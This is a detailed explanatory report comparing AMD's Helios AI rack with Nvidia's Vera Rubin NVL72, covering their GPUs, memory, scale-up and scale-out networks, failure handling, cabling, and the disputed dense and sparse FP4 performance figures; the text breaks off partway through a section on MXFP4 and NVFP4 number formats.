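# AMD's Helios rack and Nvidia's Vera Rubin: specifications, cost, delivery and data-center plans

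## What Helios is, and the Nvidia rack it competes with

Helios is a cabinet-sized computer from the American chip company AMD for training and running large AI models. It joins 72 of AMD's Instinct MI455X GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations at once, in a liquid-cooled rack with the CPUs, switches and network cards they need. AMD launched it on July 23, 2026, to compete with the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack from Nvidia, the company that dominates AI hardware. *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's launch announcement for investors, describes Helios as the company's "first rack-scale AI solution". A rack-scale system is a full rack of processors, switches, power and cooling that a company designs and sells as one computer.

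### Why a large model needs a whole rack

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a GPU works at full speed only on numbers stored in its own memory. Both companies' new GPUs use HBM4, the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of it, and Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB. Nvidia illustrates its rack's performance with models including Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter (the FP4 format) and a terabyte at 8 bits (FP8), so neither GPU can hold it alone in either format. The model also needs memory for working data, which grows with the length of the texts it processes and the number of people using it at once.

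Operators therefore split a model over several GPUs, usually more than they need to fit it in memory, so that each GPU has less to read and compute for each piece of output. But the GPUs then have to pass partial results to each other many times for every word of output, and if the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle.

This is why AI hardware has two kinds of network. The scale-up network uses very fast links to make the GPUs inside one rack work as a single machine. The scale-out network is slower and joins racks into a cluster. In October 2025, AMD (2025) described Helios as having up to 260 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth and 43 of scale-out, a ratio of about six to one. A model that fits inside the scale-up network keeps most of its traffic off the slower links.

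For years, the fast links connected only the eight GPUs inside a server, and that server was the unit customers bought. AMD stayed with this unit longer than Nvidia did. In footnotes to its June 2025 announcements, AMD (2025) still compared an eight-GPU MI355X platform with an eight-GPU Nvidia system. AMD's racks of that time could hold up to 128 MI355X GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Lays Out Full Stack Vision for AI Infrastructure* (2025). That is more than Helios holds, and AMD already called these racks rack-scale infrastructure. But a full rack consisted of sixteen eight-GPU servers, and traffic between them used the slower network. Helios extends the fast network beyond the single server.

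The change also affects how to read AMD's comparisons. By October 2025 the company was comparing a whole Helios rack with one eight-GPU MI355X platform and reporting a 36-fold gain in peak performance, the theoretical maximum arithmetic the chips could do per second. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about fourfold.

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. They place different demands on hardware. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a single job that thousands of GPUs work on in sync for weeks or months. AMD estimated in 2025 that training a typical notable model takes 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that finishing in a month would require about 276 racks of its older MI300X GPUs. At that scale, the scale-out network and the reliability of the whole cluster matter as much as the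 speed of any one rack.

Inference consists of many separate requests, and a single rack or part of one can often handle each request. The operator cares about how many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) the rack produces for its cost, and how quickly each user gets them. A rack can be good at inference and still be a poor choice for training.

### Nvidia's three generations of the rack

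Nvidia made the rack a product before AMD did. In March 2024 it announced systems with its GB200 chips for trillion-parameter models (Nvidia, 2024). The GB200 NVL72 held 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up network, joined the GPUs into what Nvidia calls a single domain. The GB300 NVL72 also had 72 GPUs, but raised the memory of each from 192 to 288 GB and delivered about 50 percent more performance, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). The third generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. (Some articles from 2025 call it the NVL144, because Nvidia then counted each GPU's two pieces of silicon separately.) Nvidia claims that the new rack cuts the cost of a million tokens to a tenth of the GB200 rack's, and that it can train a certain type of large model with a quarter as many GPUs. Both figures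 are projections for workloads Nvidia chose. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a comparison from January, gives a more modest guess of 1.5 to 2 times the GB300's speed for most unmodified software.

Helios is AMD's first rack of this kind, while Vera Rubin is Nvidia's third. Nvidia and its customers have therefore had two earlier generations to learn how 72 tightly linked GPUs fail and how to keep them running. That experience doesn't indicate which company's chip is faster.

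### How AMD got there

AMD had supplied chips that other companies built into servers. To design a whole rack, it agreed in 2024 to pay $4.9 billion for ZT Systems, a company in Secaucus, New Jersey, that designed and manufactured servers for the largest cloud companies. CRN's *AMD Makes Sanmina A Top AI Ally* describes the purchase as a way to mount a larger challenge to Nvidia. The deal closed on March 31, 2025. AMD moved the design teams into its data center business and started looking for a company to take over the factories (AMD, 2025). Forrest Norrod, who runs the data center business, said AMD bought ZT because customers would benefit considerably if AMD could shorten the time it takes to design and install a cluster.

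Sanmina, a contract manufacturer, bought ZT's factories in October 2025 for $3 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $450 million was contingent. AMD therefore paid roughly $1.9 to $2.4 billion, net, for the engineers and the teams that help customers install their systems. It also made Sanmina its preferred partner for bringing new racks into production (AMD, 2025). ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) lists ZT's engineering, alongside AMD's own chips, as part of what went into Helios.

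AMD previewed Helios between those two transactions, on June 12, 2025, at its annual Advancing AI event. *AMD unveils AI server as OpenAI taps its newest chips* (Cherney and Nellis, 2025) reported that AMD planned the server for 2026 and meant it to challenge Nvidia's flagship products. The performance figures were then engineering estimates for a GPU that AMD had not finished.

Four months later, at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2025, Meta introduced Open Rack Wide, a public specification for a double-width rack. Meta had helped found the project in 2011 so that companies could share designs for data center hardware. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) names Helios as a design that follows the specification. AMD (2025) first showed a Helios rack in public at the same summit, as a static display.

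Earlier Open Compute racks were single-width and mostly held general-purpose servers. According to AMD's product page for Helios, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, the extra width allows for more power, liquid cooling, and trays wide enough for several large GPUs. It also spreads the weight over more floor and makes the trays easier to service. Open Rack Wide specifies the frame and how power and cooling reach the equipment, but leaves the choice of processors to whoever fills the rack. Publishing it did not tie Meta to AMD, and the same announcement covers new Meta network switches that use Nvidia's Spectrum Ethernet technology.

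AMD describes Helios as a reference design and "not a product for sale". Other manufacturers, including HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Bull, build and sell their own versions. A customer's delivery date therefore depends both on AMD's chips and on how well the manufacturer assembles the rack.

### The launch and AMD's case for the rack

At the San Francisco launch, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su said Helios was "in full production" and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD made three main arguments for buying it.

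AMD's boldest claim was about speed. In its launch release, AMD (2026) headed the section on Helios "The Highest Performance Rack-Scale AI Solution". In a companion note, AMD (2026) supports this by saying that, compared with Vera Rubin NVL72, Helios has 15 percent more peak FP4 performance, 50 percent more memory, 50 percent more scale-out bandwidth, and up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar (output divided by the cost of the hardware time used to produce it). AMD calculated or modeled all of these figures itself.

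Outside opinion in July was favorable but did not go that far. *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* (Morgan, 2026) judged AMD "without question competitive" with Nvidia in hardware, from chips to racks. It added that the big cloud companies badly want an alternative to Nvidia, both to keep pressure on it and to reduce their supply risk. Pareekh Jain, an analyst interviewed in *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026), thought Nvidia's rack was faster in raw inference and in the links between its chips, while AMD's was better in memory and value for money. By his account, "highest performance" is the wrong description of Helios. Both gave their views before AMD had shipped a production rack.

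AMD also promotes Helios as open, in contrast to systems that lock customers into a single vendor. It says open standards give customers a choice of switches, network cards and management software. The frame follows the Open Rack Wide standard. The scale-up network uses UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), which runs an open industry standard for linking GPUs on Ethernet, where Nvidia uses NVLink. The scale-out network also uses Ethernet. AMD's GPU programming software, ROCm, is open source, while Nvidia's CUDA is proprietary.

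It is less clear how much freedom that gives a buyer. Nvidia's rack can also use Ethernet for scale-out, and Nvidia counts more than 80 partners for its rack design, so neither feature alone sets Helios apart. The clearest hardware difference is in the scale-up network. AMD makes all the GPUs, CPUs and network cards in Helios, so a customer has more choice of who builds the rack's frame and network than of who makes its processors. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data center GPU business, told ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) that with Helios "we provide all the components", so that customers get the full benefit of designing them together. Nvidia makes the same case for its own rack.

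AMD presented Helios as one machine for both large-scale inference and frontier training, but mostly emphasized inference. Su told the audience that 2026 was the first year in which the world used more computing power to run models than to train them, and Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026) quotes AMD's estimate that inference would take "roughly 60%" of global AI compute capacity. AMD has an interest in that estimate, since inference is where it most hopes to take business from Nvidia. Even if the estimate is right, about 40 percent of capacity is left for training and other work, and the companies that train frontier models are among AMD's largest customers. Yet AMD's main comparison with Vera Rubin, tokens per dollar, measures inference, and neither the release nor the companion note compares the two racks on a training run.

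Neither company relies on one rack for every kind of inference. For customers who need very fast answers, AMD announced a joint system with the chip company Cerebras, in which Helios processes the prompt and Cerebras hardware generates the reply. Nvidia pairs Vera Rubin with separate racks of its Groq 3 LPX hardware.

### What is in the rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays and six switch trays. Each compute tray has four GPUs and one CPU, and ServeTheHome found two Broadcom switch chips in each switch tray.

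| Part | In one Helios rack |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 AMD Instinct MI455X |
| CPUs | 18 AMD EPYC "Venice" |
| GPU memory | 31 TB of HBM4 |
| Scale-up switches | 12 Broadcom Tomahawk 6 |

On November 12, 2026, AMD added a second option, the MI450X, which has 288 GB of memory and the same core computing hardware (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). A rack of MI450Xs would hold 20.7 TB, the same as Vera Rubin NVL72, so the claim of 50 percent more memory applies only to the MI455X version. The names are easy to confuse because in 2025 AMD used "MI450" for the whole series, including the 432 GB part it now sells as the MI455X, and some purchase agreements still use the older name.

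### What a buyer has to find out

AMD has never before linked 72 GPUs into one machine, and it is using Ethernet to do so. A buyer needs to know whether the rack behaves as a single computer, how it compares with Vera Rubin when both companies' figures use the same definitions, and whether the 30 percent advantage in tokens per dollar holds at the prices customers pay. Customers' software also has to run well on the rack, so a buyer needs to know how ready ROCm is for both training and inference.

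For anyone building a data center, delivery timing matters as much as speed. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* notes that the choice of AI platform also determines the network, cooling layout, rack dimensions and electrical distribution. Builders have to make those choices long before the racks arrive. They therefore need to know what "full production" meant in July, how many racks have reached customers since, and how much of the supply OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have already reserved, and on what terms. They also need to know whether those answers are firm enough to design a building around.

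## How 72 GPUs work as one machine in the Helios rack

Shared memory joins the 18 compute trays of a Helios rack into one machine. A program on any of the 72 GPUs can read and write the memory of the other 71 directly, while GPUs in different racks have to send each other messages. How useful this sharing is depends on how fast data moves between the GPUs and on what happens when a link or switch fails. Both depend on the wiring, which starts inside the GPU.

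### Inside the MI455X package

The MI455X is a package of 12 pieces of silicon, called dies, and 12 stacks of HBM4 memory. Eight of the dies do the calculating. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes these eight for AMD on its 2-nanometer process, a generation ahead of the one Nvidia uses for Rubin. Each compute die has 32 active processing units, for a total of 256. According to xpu.pub (2026), each also has two spare units, so a small manufacturing defect doesn't necessarily make the die unusable.

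The compute dies sit on top of two larger base dies, four on each. Each base die contains the wiring between its compute dies, the controllers for six memory stacks, and 96 MB of cache, a small, fast memory for data the processor uses repeatedly. The GPU's 12 memory stacks hold 36 GB each, or 432 GB in total, and together deliver up to 23.3 TB/s. The link between the two base dies carries about 14 TB/s counting both directions, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026). Operators can run the GPU as a single unit or divide it into halves that each use only the nearer memory. AMD says dividing the GPU reduces delays for software written for that mode, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

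AMD once planned to add up to a terabyte of slower memory beside each GPU, according to Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a critical analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe AMD left it out of the final design because memory supplies were tight.

Two input/output dies, one at each end of the package, handle all data entering or leaving it. The dies are identical, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, but the one facing the back of the tray serves only the scale-up network. The one facing the front connects the GPU to its CPU and to the network cards for the scale-out network.

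Small dies have fewer defects than large ones, and using them lets AMD reserve the 2-nanometer process for the parts that gain most from it, but the package is harder to assemble. ServeTheHome describes this as a bet that AMD will lose less to bad bonds between dies than it would have lost to bad dies. Shan and colleagues put the package's processor silicon at 3,470 square millimeters, by far the most in any package now shipping.

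### From one GPU to the whole rack

Servers built with AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, needed no switches to connect their eight GPUs. Each GPU had a 153 GB/s link to each of the other seven. Two GPUs exchanging a lot of data could use only the one link between them, even when their other links were idle. The number of links also grows quickly with the number of GPUs. Connecting 72 GPUs this way would take 2,556 links, with 71 at each GPU.

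Helios instead connects every GPU to all 12 of the rack's switches, so data gets from any GPU to any other through exactly one switch. AMD explains its reasons in a white paper on the design. Two GPUs can devote their full bandwidth to each other if a job calls for it. All routes are equally fast, so software doesn't have to place work according to which GPUs are neighbors. Every connection also gets the same protection against errors.

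The GPUs read and write each other's memory using common rules from UALink, whose industry consortium had released version 1.0 by mid-2025, according to APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025). UALoE, the version in Helios, packs UALink's read and write commands into Ethernet packets that ordinary Ethernet switches can forward. StorageReview found that the switches need only fixed forwarding tables and a standard form of flow control to do this. The unusual hardware is in the GPU, where AMD built in dozens of Ethernet interfaces. It made them small enough to fit by leaving out whatever they didn't need for short links between GPUs.

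ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers AMD's August conference presentation on how programs in the rack share memory. A program on one tray makes a region of its GPU's memory available, and a program on another tray adds that region to its own set of addresses. When software requests a large transfer, a control unit in the GPU splits the request into pieces and hands them to transfer engines beside the outgoing links. The engines spread the pieces across the available links and avoid congested ones. The GPU's processing units can keep calculating during the transfer, and programmers don't have to write their software around the rack's wiring.

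The speed of the network follows from the number of lanes. A lane is an electrical channel that carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction, and every GPU has 72 of them:

72 × 200 Gbit/s = 14,400 Gbit/s = 14.4 Tbit/s

A byte is eight bits, so each GPU's bandwidth is 1.8 TB/s in each direction. AMD usually adds the two directions and quotes 3.6 TB/s, the same as Nvidia's Rubin. Each GPU has 72 lanes split evenly among 12 switches, so six lanes go to each switch. The remaining figures are multiples of these.

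| | Lanes | Each direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU to one switch | 6 | 0.15 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |
| One GPU to all 12 switches | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| One switch to all 72 GPUs | 432 | 10.8 TB/s | 21.6 TB/s |
| Whole rack | 5,184 | 129.6 TB/s | 259.2 TB/s |

AMD rounds the last figure to 260 TB/s. In its documents, it also counts the same 72 lanes as 36 links of two lanes each or as 18 adapters of four lanes each.

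The 260 TB/s is the total when all 72 GPUs send and receive at full speed. Each GPU can receive at most 1.8 TB/s from the rest of the rack, while its own memory is about 13 times faster, at 23.3 TB/s. So although the GPUs share the rack's 31 TB of memory, software still has to keep the data each GPU uses most in that GPU's own memory. The scale-out network is slower again, at most 0.3 TB/s each way per GPU.

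These figures are theoretical peaks. StorageReview reports that AMD measured 3.2 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth on working hardware, 89 percent of the peak for one GPU. AMD's own test measured only transfer speed, so it doesn't show how fast a large model runs across all 72 GPUs.

### Why each switch has 80 spare lanes

The switch is Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a general-purpose Ethernet chip that cloud companies also use in their ordinary data center networks. Helios uses 432 of the chip's 512 lanes and leaves the other 80, about one in six, unconnected.

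The rack needs at least 12 switches to connect its GPUs evenly. Ten would provide fewer than the 5,184 lanes required. Eleven would provide enough, but each GPU's 36 links can't be divided equally among 11 switches. With 12, each GPU has three links to every switch.

Shan and colleagues attribute the waste to AMD's use of an off-the-shelf chip. Companies are developing 115.2 Tbit/s UALink switches, whose capacity would divide evenly among 72 GPUs, and nine of them would be enough for the rack. But they were too far off for AMD to design Helios around them. Nvidia designed its own switch chip for a 72-GPU rack and uses all of its capacity. The spare lanes don't slow Helios down, because the GPUs have no more lanes to connect to them, but AMD's customers are paying for some switch capacity they can't use.

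### What happens when a part fails

A training job can run for weeks, and some of the rack's thousands of high-speed connections will fail. The 12 switches work independently, so if one goes down, any two GPUs still have 11 routes between them. AMD has published the percentage of bandwidth a GPU loses in three kinds of failure, which equals the share of its 36 links that stop working.

| Failure | Links lost | Share of bandwidth lost | Left per affected GPU |
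|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 of 36, on one GPU | about 3% | 3.5 TB/s |
| One of 12 switches | 3 of 36, on every GPU | about 8% | 3.3 TB/s |
| One of six switch trays | 6 of 36, on every GPU | about 17% | 3.0 TB/s |

The hardware corrects brief errors by resending lost packets. If a link stays down, the transfer engines automatically switch to the remaining routes. The GPU's processing units also read and write remote memory directly, and software has to reroute that traffic, which AMD says takes about a second after a single link failure. The job pauses briefly and then continues with less bandwidth.

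The effect on a job can be smaller or larger than the table suggests. A job that spends little time on communication may hardly slow down. But in training the GPUs work in step, so one GPU with a broken link can keep the other 71 waiting. A 3 percent loss on one GPU could slow training almost as much as the same loss on all 72.

Nvidia's rack loses less bandwidth than AMD's when a switch fails. It spreads each GPU's links over 36 switch chips in nine trays, so losing a tray removes about 11 percent of the GPU's bandwidth. According to StorageReview, AMD argues that its rack, with 12 switches, has fewer chips, cables and connectors that can break. Operating experience will have to show which advantage matters more.

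When a compute tray fails, the job loses the tray's four GPUs and everything in their memory. Rerouting can't recover them, so the job may have to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. To limit the damage, AMD lets operators divide the 18 compute trays, in any combination, into isolated groups called virtual pods, or vPods. A failed tray then stops only the work in its own group.

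Virtual pods also let a cloud company rent parts of one rack to different customers. The network hardware blocks each pod from the others' memory and can encrypt the traffic on every link. But according to ServeTheHome, AMD warned in a footnote to its Hot Chips talk that a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) could undermine some of the current MI455X's guarantees against tampering, though customers' data would stay confidential.

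Virtual pods help less with frontier training. If one job uses all 72 GPUs, the pod is the whole rack, and a failed tray stops everything in it. A job that spans hundreds of racks has hundreds of times as many trays that can fail.

Technicians can replace any of the 24 trays while the rack is running. The power, coolant and data connectors at the back of each tray join up as it slides in, so nobody has to drain the coolant or plug in cables by hand. A tray weighs about 170 pounds, and a switch tray takes about 690 pounds of force to seat, so AMD gave the trays wide lever handles. AMD promises "no disruption to the other 23 trays" during a swap. By its own figures, however, removing a switch tray cuts every GPU's bandwidth by a sixth until the replacement is in, so in that case the promise can only mean that the other trays keep running.

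A program called AMD Fabric Manager runs the scale-up network. It checks the cabling when the rack starts up, sets up the virtual pods and coordinates rerouting. Three copies run on the switch trays' processors. If one fails, the other two take over. If two fail, operators can still view the network's settings but can't change them.

AMD says in *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) that all this recovery happens without an operator stepping in and without ending the job. AMD published that on launch day, before it had shipped a production rack, so it describes what the design should do. Customers will need failure records from racks in service to know how well the recovery works.

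### The network between racks

Each compute tray connects to networks outside the rack in two ways. One network card handles users' requests and the replies. AMD's Vulcano cards connect the tray to the scale-out network, which links racks to each other. Each Vulcano card has one 800 Gbit/s Ethernet port and attaches directly to a GPU, so traffic between racks doesn't pass through the CPU.

A GPU can have two or three of these cards. With three, it can send 2.4 Tbit/s (300 GB/s), and the whole rack reaches the 43 TB/s that AMD advertises, counting both directions. With two, the rack reaches 28.8 TB/s.

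AMD's 50 percent lead over Vera Rubin in scale-out bandwidth comes entirely from the third network card, so buyers should check how many cards their version has. StorageReview says Helios ships with three, but Shan and colleagues expect most customers to have two. In AMD's simulation of a training run on 8,000 GPUs, the third card made the job finish about 13 percent faster. Several of AMD's main networking claims depend on simulations like this one, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026).

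The usual problem with Ethernet in large AI clusters is congestion. A conventional network sends each stream of data along one fixed route. This works well for thousands of small streams, which spread across the routes by chance. But training produces a few enormous streams that start at the same moment. Two of them may take the same route while other routes are unused, and GPUs across the cluster then wait for the slowest transfer.

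Vulcano cards deal with this by packet spraying, which sends the packets of a single stream over all the available routes. This evens out the load, and a broken route affects only some of a stream's packets. Shan and colleagues say recovery then takes milliseconds.

Sprayed packets arrive out of order, which causes trouble for RoCEv2, an older and widely used method of moving data between machines' memories over Ethernet. When RoCEv2 detects a gap, it traditionally resends everything from the missing packet onward. A Vulcano card instead writes each packet into the right place in GPU memory as it arrives, and the sender resends only the missing packets.

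Spraying alone could also spread congestion to every route, so the card monitors each route and shifts traffic away from those starting to fill up. AMD calls this path-aware congestion control. It is particularly useful when many GPUs send data to one GPU at the same time, as they often do when combining results during training.

The cards also help keep the network simple as a cluster grows. Shan and colleagues work through an example with 131,000 GPUs and two Vulcano cards per GPU. Each card splits its 800 Gbit/s port into four 200 Gbit/s connections, so each GPU has eight connections, each to a separate network. Each network needs 768 Tomahawk 6 switches in two layers, or 6,144 switches across all eight. Without the split, each switch could connect to 128 devices instead of 512, and two layers could link only about 8,000 GPUs at full speed. A bigger cluster would need a third layer, which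 would add switches and delay.

Nvidia solves the same congestion problem with its own network cards and switches working together. AMD handles most of the congestion control in the card, so customers can use switches from different makers, including switches that already balance traffic. The card is programmable and supports several transport protocols, including MRC, which OpenAI developed with AMD and other companies to send data over many routes at once. Customers therefore have a real choice of suppliers for the network between racks, but much less choice inside the rack.

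### Criticisms of the design

The companies behind UALink intended it to run on switches built for it. According to ServeTheHome, none were available in time for Helios, so AMD used Ethernet. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* called this "not exactly a way UALink was meant to be used". Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance.

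The main worry about linking GPUs over Ethernet is delay. Helios largely avoids one source of it because interfaces built into the GPUs put UALink's memory reads and writes straight into Ethernet packets. In other Ethernet systems, a network card must first translate them into a different kind of command, as Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* explains. Helios's packets also pass through only one switch. But a purpose-built switch might still be faster than a general-purpose one, and AMD's white paper calls the network "low-latency" without giving a number. Until someone publishes measurements, buyers can't tell how much delay Ethernet adds. Any added delay would matter most for work that involves many small exchanges between GPUs.

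AMD defends Ethernet as a mature technology with many suppliers, and it has contributed to ESUN, an industry effort to adapt Ethernet for scale-up networks. But Shan and colleagues say Broadcom is so far the only company selling a switch chip with this capacity and 200 Gbit/s lanes, so AMD had no other supplier for it. HPE developed its own switch for its version of Helios, but that rack also uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, according to ITPro's *HPE and AMD reveal first Helios offering for cloud service providers*.

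For now, AMD can't deliver a rack without 12 chips from Broadcom, and its future racks depend partly on Broadcom's plans. Relying on Broadcom also complicates repairs and development. If a link between a GPU and a switch keeps failing, AMD and Broadcom have to work out together which end is at fault, while Nvidia makes both ends itself. But an open standard makes it easier for other companies to offer a compatible switch later.

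The remaining criticisms are about copper wiring. AMD, like its competitors, is avoiding optical links inside the rack for as long as it can, to save money and power. Each lane needs two pairs of wires, one for each direction, so a rack has 10,368 pairs running through four cable cartridges at the back. AMD put the switch trays in the middle, with nine compute trays above them and nine below, which shortens the longest cable runs. Even so, 200 Gbit/s signals weaken quickly in copper, and AMD uses two remedies that Nvidia has avoided in Vera Rubin.

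Helios uses flyover cables between the GPUs and the Vulcano cards, and inside the switch trays. These cables carry signals above a circuit board, where they lose less strength than in the board's printed copper tracks. Shan and colleagues object that the cables get in the way of cooling and repairs, and that assembly workers can damage them or connect them badly. Each switch tray has 1,728 wire pairs to connect. Nvidia had so much difficulty with flyover cables in its GB200 and GB300 racks that it designed Vera Rubin's trays without cables. Shan and colleagues say that by the time Nvidia announced the change, it was too late for AMD to do the same. They estimate that the flyover cables cost $24,576 per rack.

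AMD argues that the cables make the rack easier to manufacture, because with stronger signals, more of the finished hardware works and keeps working. It says these benefits are "often more valuable to customers than minimizing component count". Nvidia used flyover cables for two generations and then dropped them, which is a good reason to doubt AMD's claim. But AMD may not have been able to drop them, because if its signals are already weak, sending them through a circuit board would weaken them further.

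The other remedy is retimers, chips that regenerate a weakened electrical signal partway along a link. Shan and colleagues count more than 550 in a Helios rack, all made by Broadcom and placed in the switch trays, while the equivalent links in Nvidia's rack have none. They attribute the need for retimers to the circuits that send and receive signals on AMD's GPU. They suggest that AMD may have compromised the input/output die's performance on this link by designing it to handle several types. Retimers add to the rack's cost and power use, and technicians have to tune them when they first start a rack. In July, Shan and colleagues listed the cables and retimers among the reasons for a slow production ramp.

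AMD says the retimers add signal margin to keep links reliable despite small differences between parts, aging and temperature changes. It doesn't say how many retimers there are. The criticism could still be right, because a GPU that sent a stronger signal would need less retiming to reach the same margin.

The share of links that need retimers is less clear. Shan and colleagues first say that up to 85 percent of the wiring at the back of a Helios rack needs them, without limiting this to any one version. Later they say that about 85 percent of the scale-up links will have them in Meta's version, which uses a smaller GPU and different switches. Applied to the standard rack, the figure fits their count of retimers well, since 85 percent of 5,184 lanes is about 4,400, which would take about 550 chips if each handled eight lanes. But they don't show how they reached either the percentage or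 the count, so the 85 percent is best treated as an estimate.

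## Comparing the specifications of Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72

When AMD launched Helios, the two racks had equally fast scale-up networks and almost equally fast memory. Nvidia lowered both of Vera Rubin's figures in late October 2026, so AMD's launch claims use outdated ones. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change as a quiet edit to the spec sheet. The new figures are final, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), which cites ServeTheHome.

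Both racks have 72 GPUs, so the simplest way to compare them is per GPU, multiplying by 72 for the rack. The table below uses the companies' own figures. Nvidia's earlier numbers come from the specification table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, and the current ones come from Nvidia's product page. A petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second, and the network figures are totals for both directions.

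| Per GPU | Helios (MI455X) | Vera Rubin, July | Vera Rubin, now | Helios compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, dense (petaflops) | 40.26 | 35 | 35 | 15% more |
| FP4, sparse (petaflops) | none used by AMD | 50 | 50 | 19% less, using AMD's dense figure |
| FP8, dense (petaflops) | 20.13 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 15% more |
| FP16, dense (petaflops) | 5.03 | 4 | 4 | 26% more |
| Memory (GB) | 432 | 288 | 288 | 50% more |
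| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 23.3 | 22 | 19.2 | 21% more |
| Scale-up network (TB/s) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 20% more |
| Scale-out, three cards (TB/s) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 33% more |
| Scale-out, two cards (TB/s) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 11% less |
| Link to the CPU (TB/s) | 0.256 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72% less |

Helios leads on most specifications, but every figure is a theoretical peak. For FP4 and scale-out, which rack leads depends on which version of the figure a buyer uses.

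### Nvidia's two FP4 figures

Nvidia advertises 3.6 exaflops of FP4 for its rack, or 50 petaflops per GPU. Helios has 2.9 exaflops, about 19 percent less. AMD claims a 15 percent lead by comparing Helios with a second Nvidia figure of 2.52 exaflops, or 35 petaflops per GPU.

Nvidia lists both of its figures in the same table. It labels the higher one "NVFP4 Inference" and the lower one "NVFP4 Training", and explains in footnotes that the inference figure is a "sparse specification" and the training figure a "dense specification".

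Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. A dense figure counts only the multiplications the chip carries out. A sparse figure is for calculations in which some of the numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them and finish sooner. It normally includes the skipped multiplications. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have had a sparse mode that requires two of every four neighboring weights to be zero and can in theory double the speed. Rubin's sparse figure is only 43 percent above its dense one, so that rule alone doesn't explain it. Nvidia doesn't say in its table what pattern of zeros it assumes, or whether developers have to prepare a model to benefit.

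For training, the dense figure of 35 petaflops is the right one, and Nvidia uses it there. For inference, Rubin's speed depends on the model. A model with nothing to skip runs at 35 petaflops at best, and one that suits the sparse mode perfectly can reach at most 50. Rubin matches the MI455X at 40.26 petaflops, about a third of the way from 35 to 50. On paper, Rubin is therefore faster for models that get more than about a third of the possible gain from sparsity, and the MI455X is faster for models that get less.

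AMD's choice of the dense figure is therefore fair for training and defensible for inference, though AMD mentions this choice only in a footnote to its launch note. Burke (2026) pointed out in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* that the two figures describe different arithmetic, and expected the vendors to "argue past each other" about it for a year.

Part of the fivefold speedup Nvidia claims over its older Blackwell GB200 comes from comparing a sparse figure with a dense one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that in January Nvidia presented 50 petaflops as five times the GB200's speed and 35 petaflops as 3.5 times. Both multiples imply 10 petaflops for the GB200, which is its dense rate.

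Real programs run well below either chip's peak. At the launch, AMD said it had measured 20 petaflops of FP4 on working MI455X hardware, about half the rated 40.26. StorageReview says AMD used the grid size that suits the chip best, which is normal for this kind of test. A Rubin GPU would match that result by reaching 57 percent of its dense peak. Because actual speeds are so far below peak, a 15 percent difference in peaks is weak evidence of which chip would finish a real job first.

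Shan and colleagues call AMD's advantage over Rubin "relatively mild" for a package with so much more silicon, and blame AMD's weaker design of the processing units. The MI455X has slightly fewer transistors, though, with 320 billion to Rubin's 336 billion. The amount of silicon matters more for what the chip costs AMD to make than for what a customer gets out of it.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

The two FP4 peaks are also for different number formats. AMD's is for MXFP4, an open standard from the Open Compute Project, and Nvidia's is for NVFP4, Nvidia's own format.

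A 4-bit number has only 16 codes. In both MXFP4 and NVFP4, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. These values alone are too coarse for a neural network, so software divides the numbers into small blocks and stores a multiplier, or scale, with each block. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 numbers, and it must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16, stored as an 8-bit number that can also take values between powers of two. NVFP4 also adds a scale for the whole grid of numbers.

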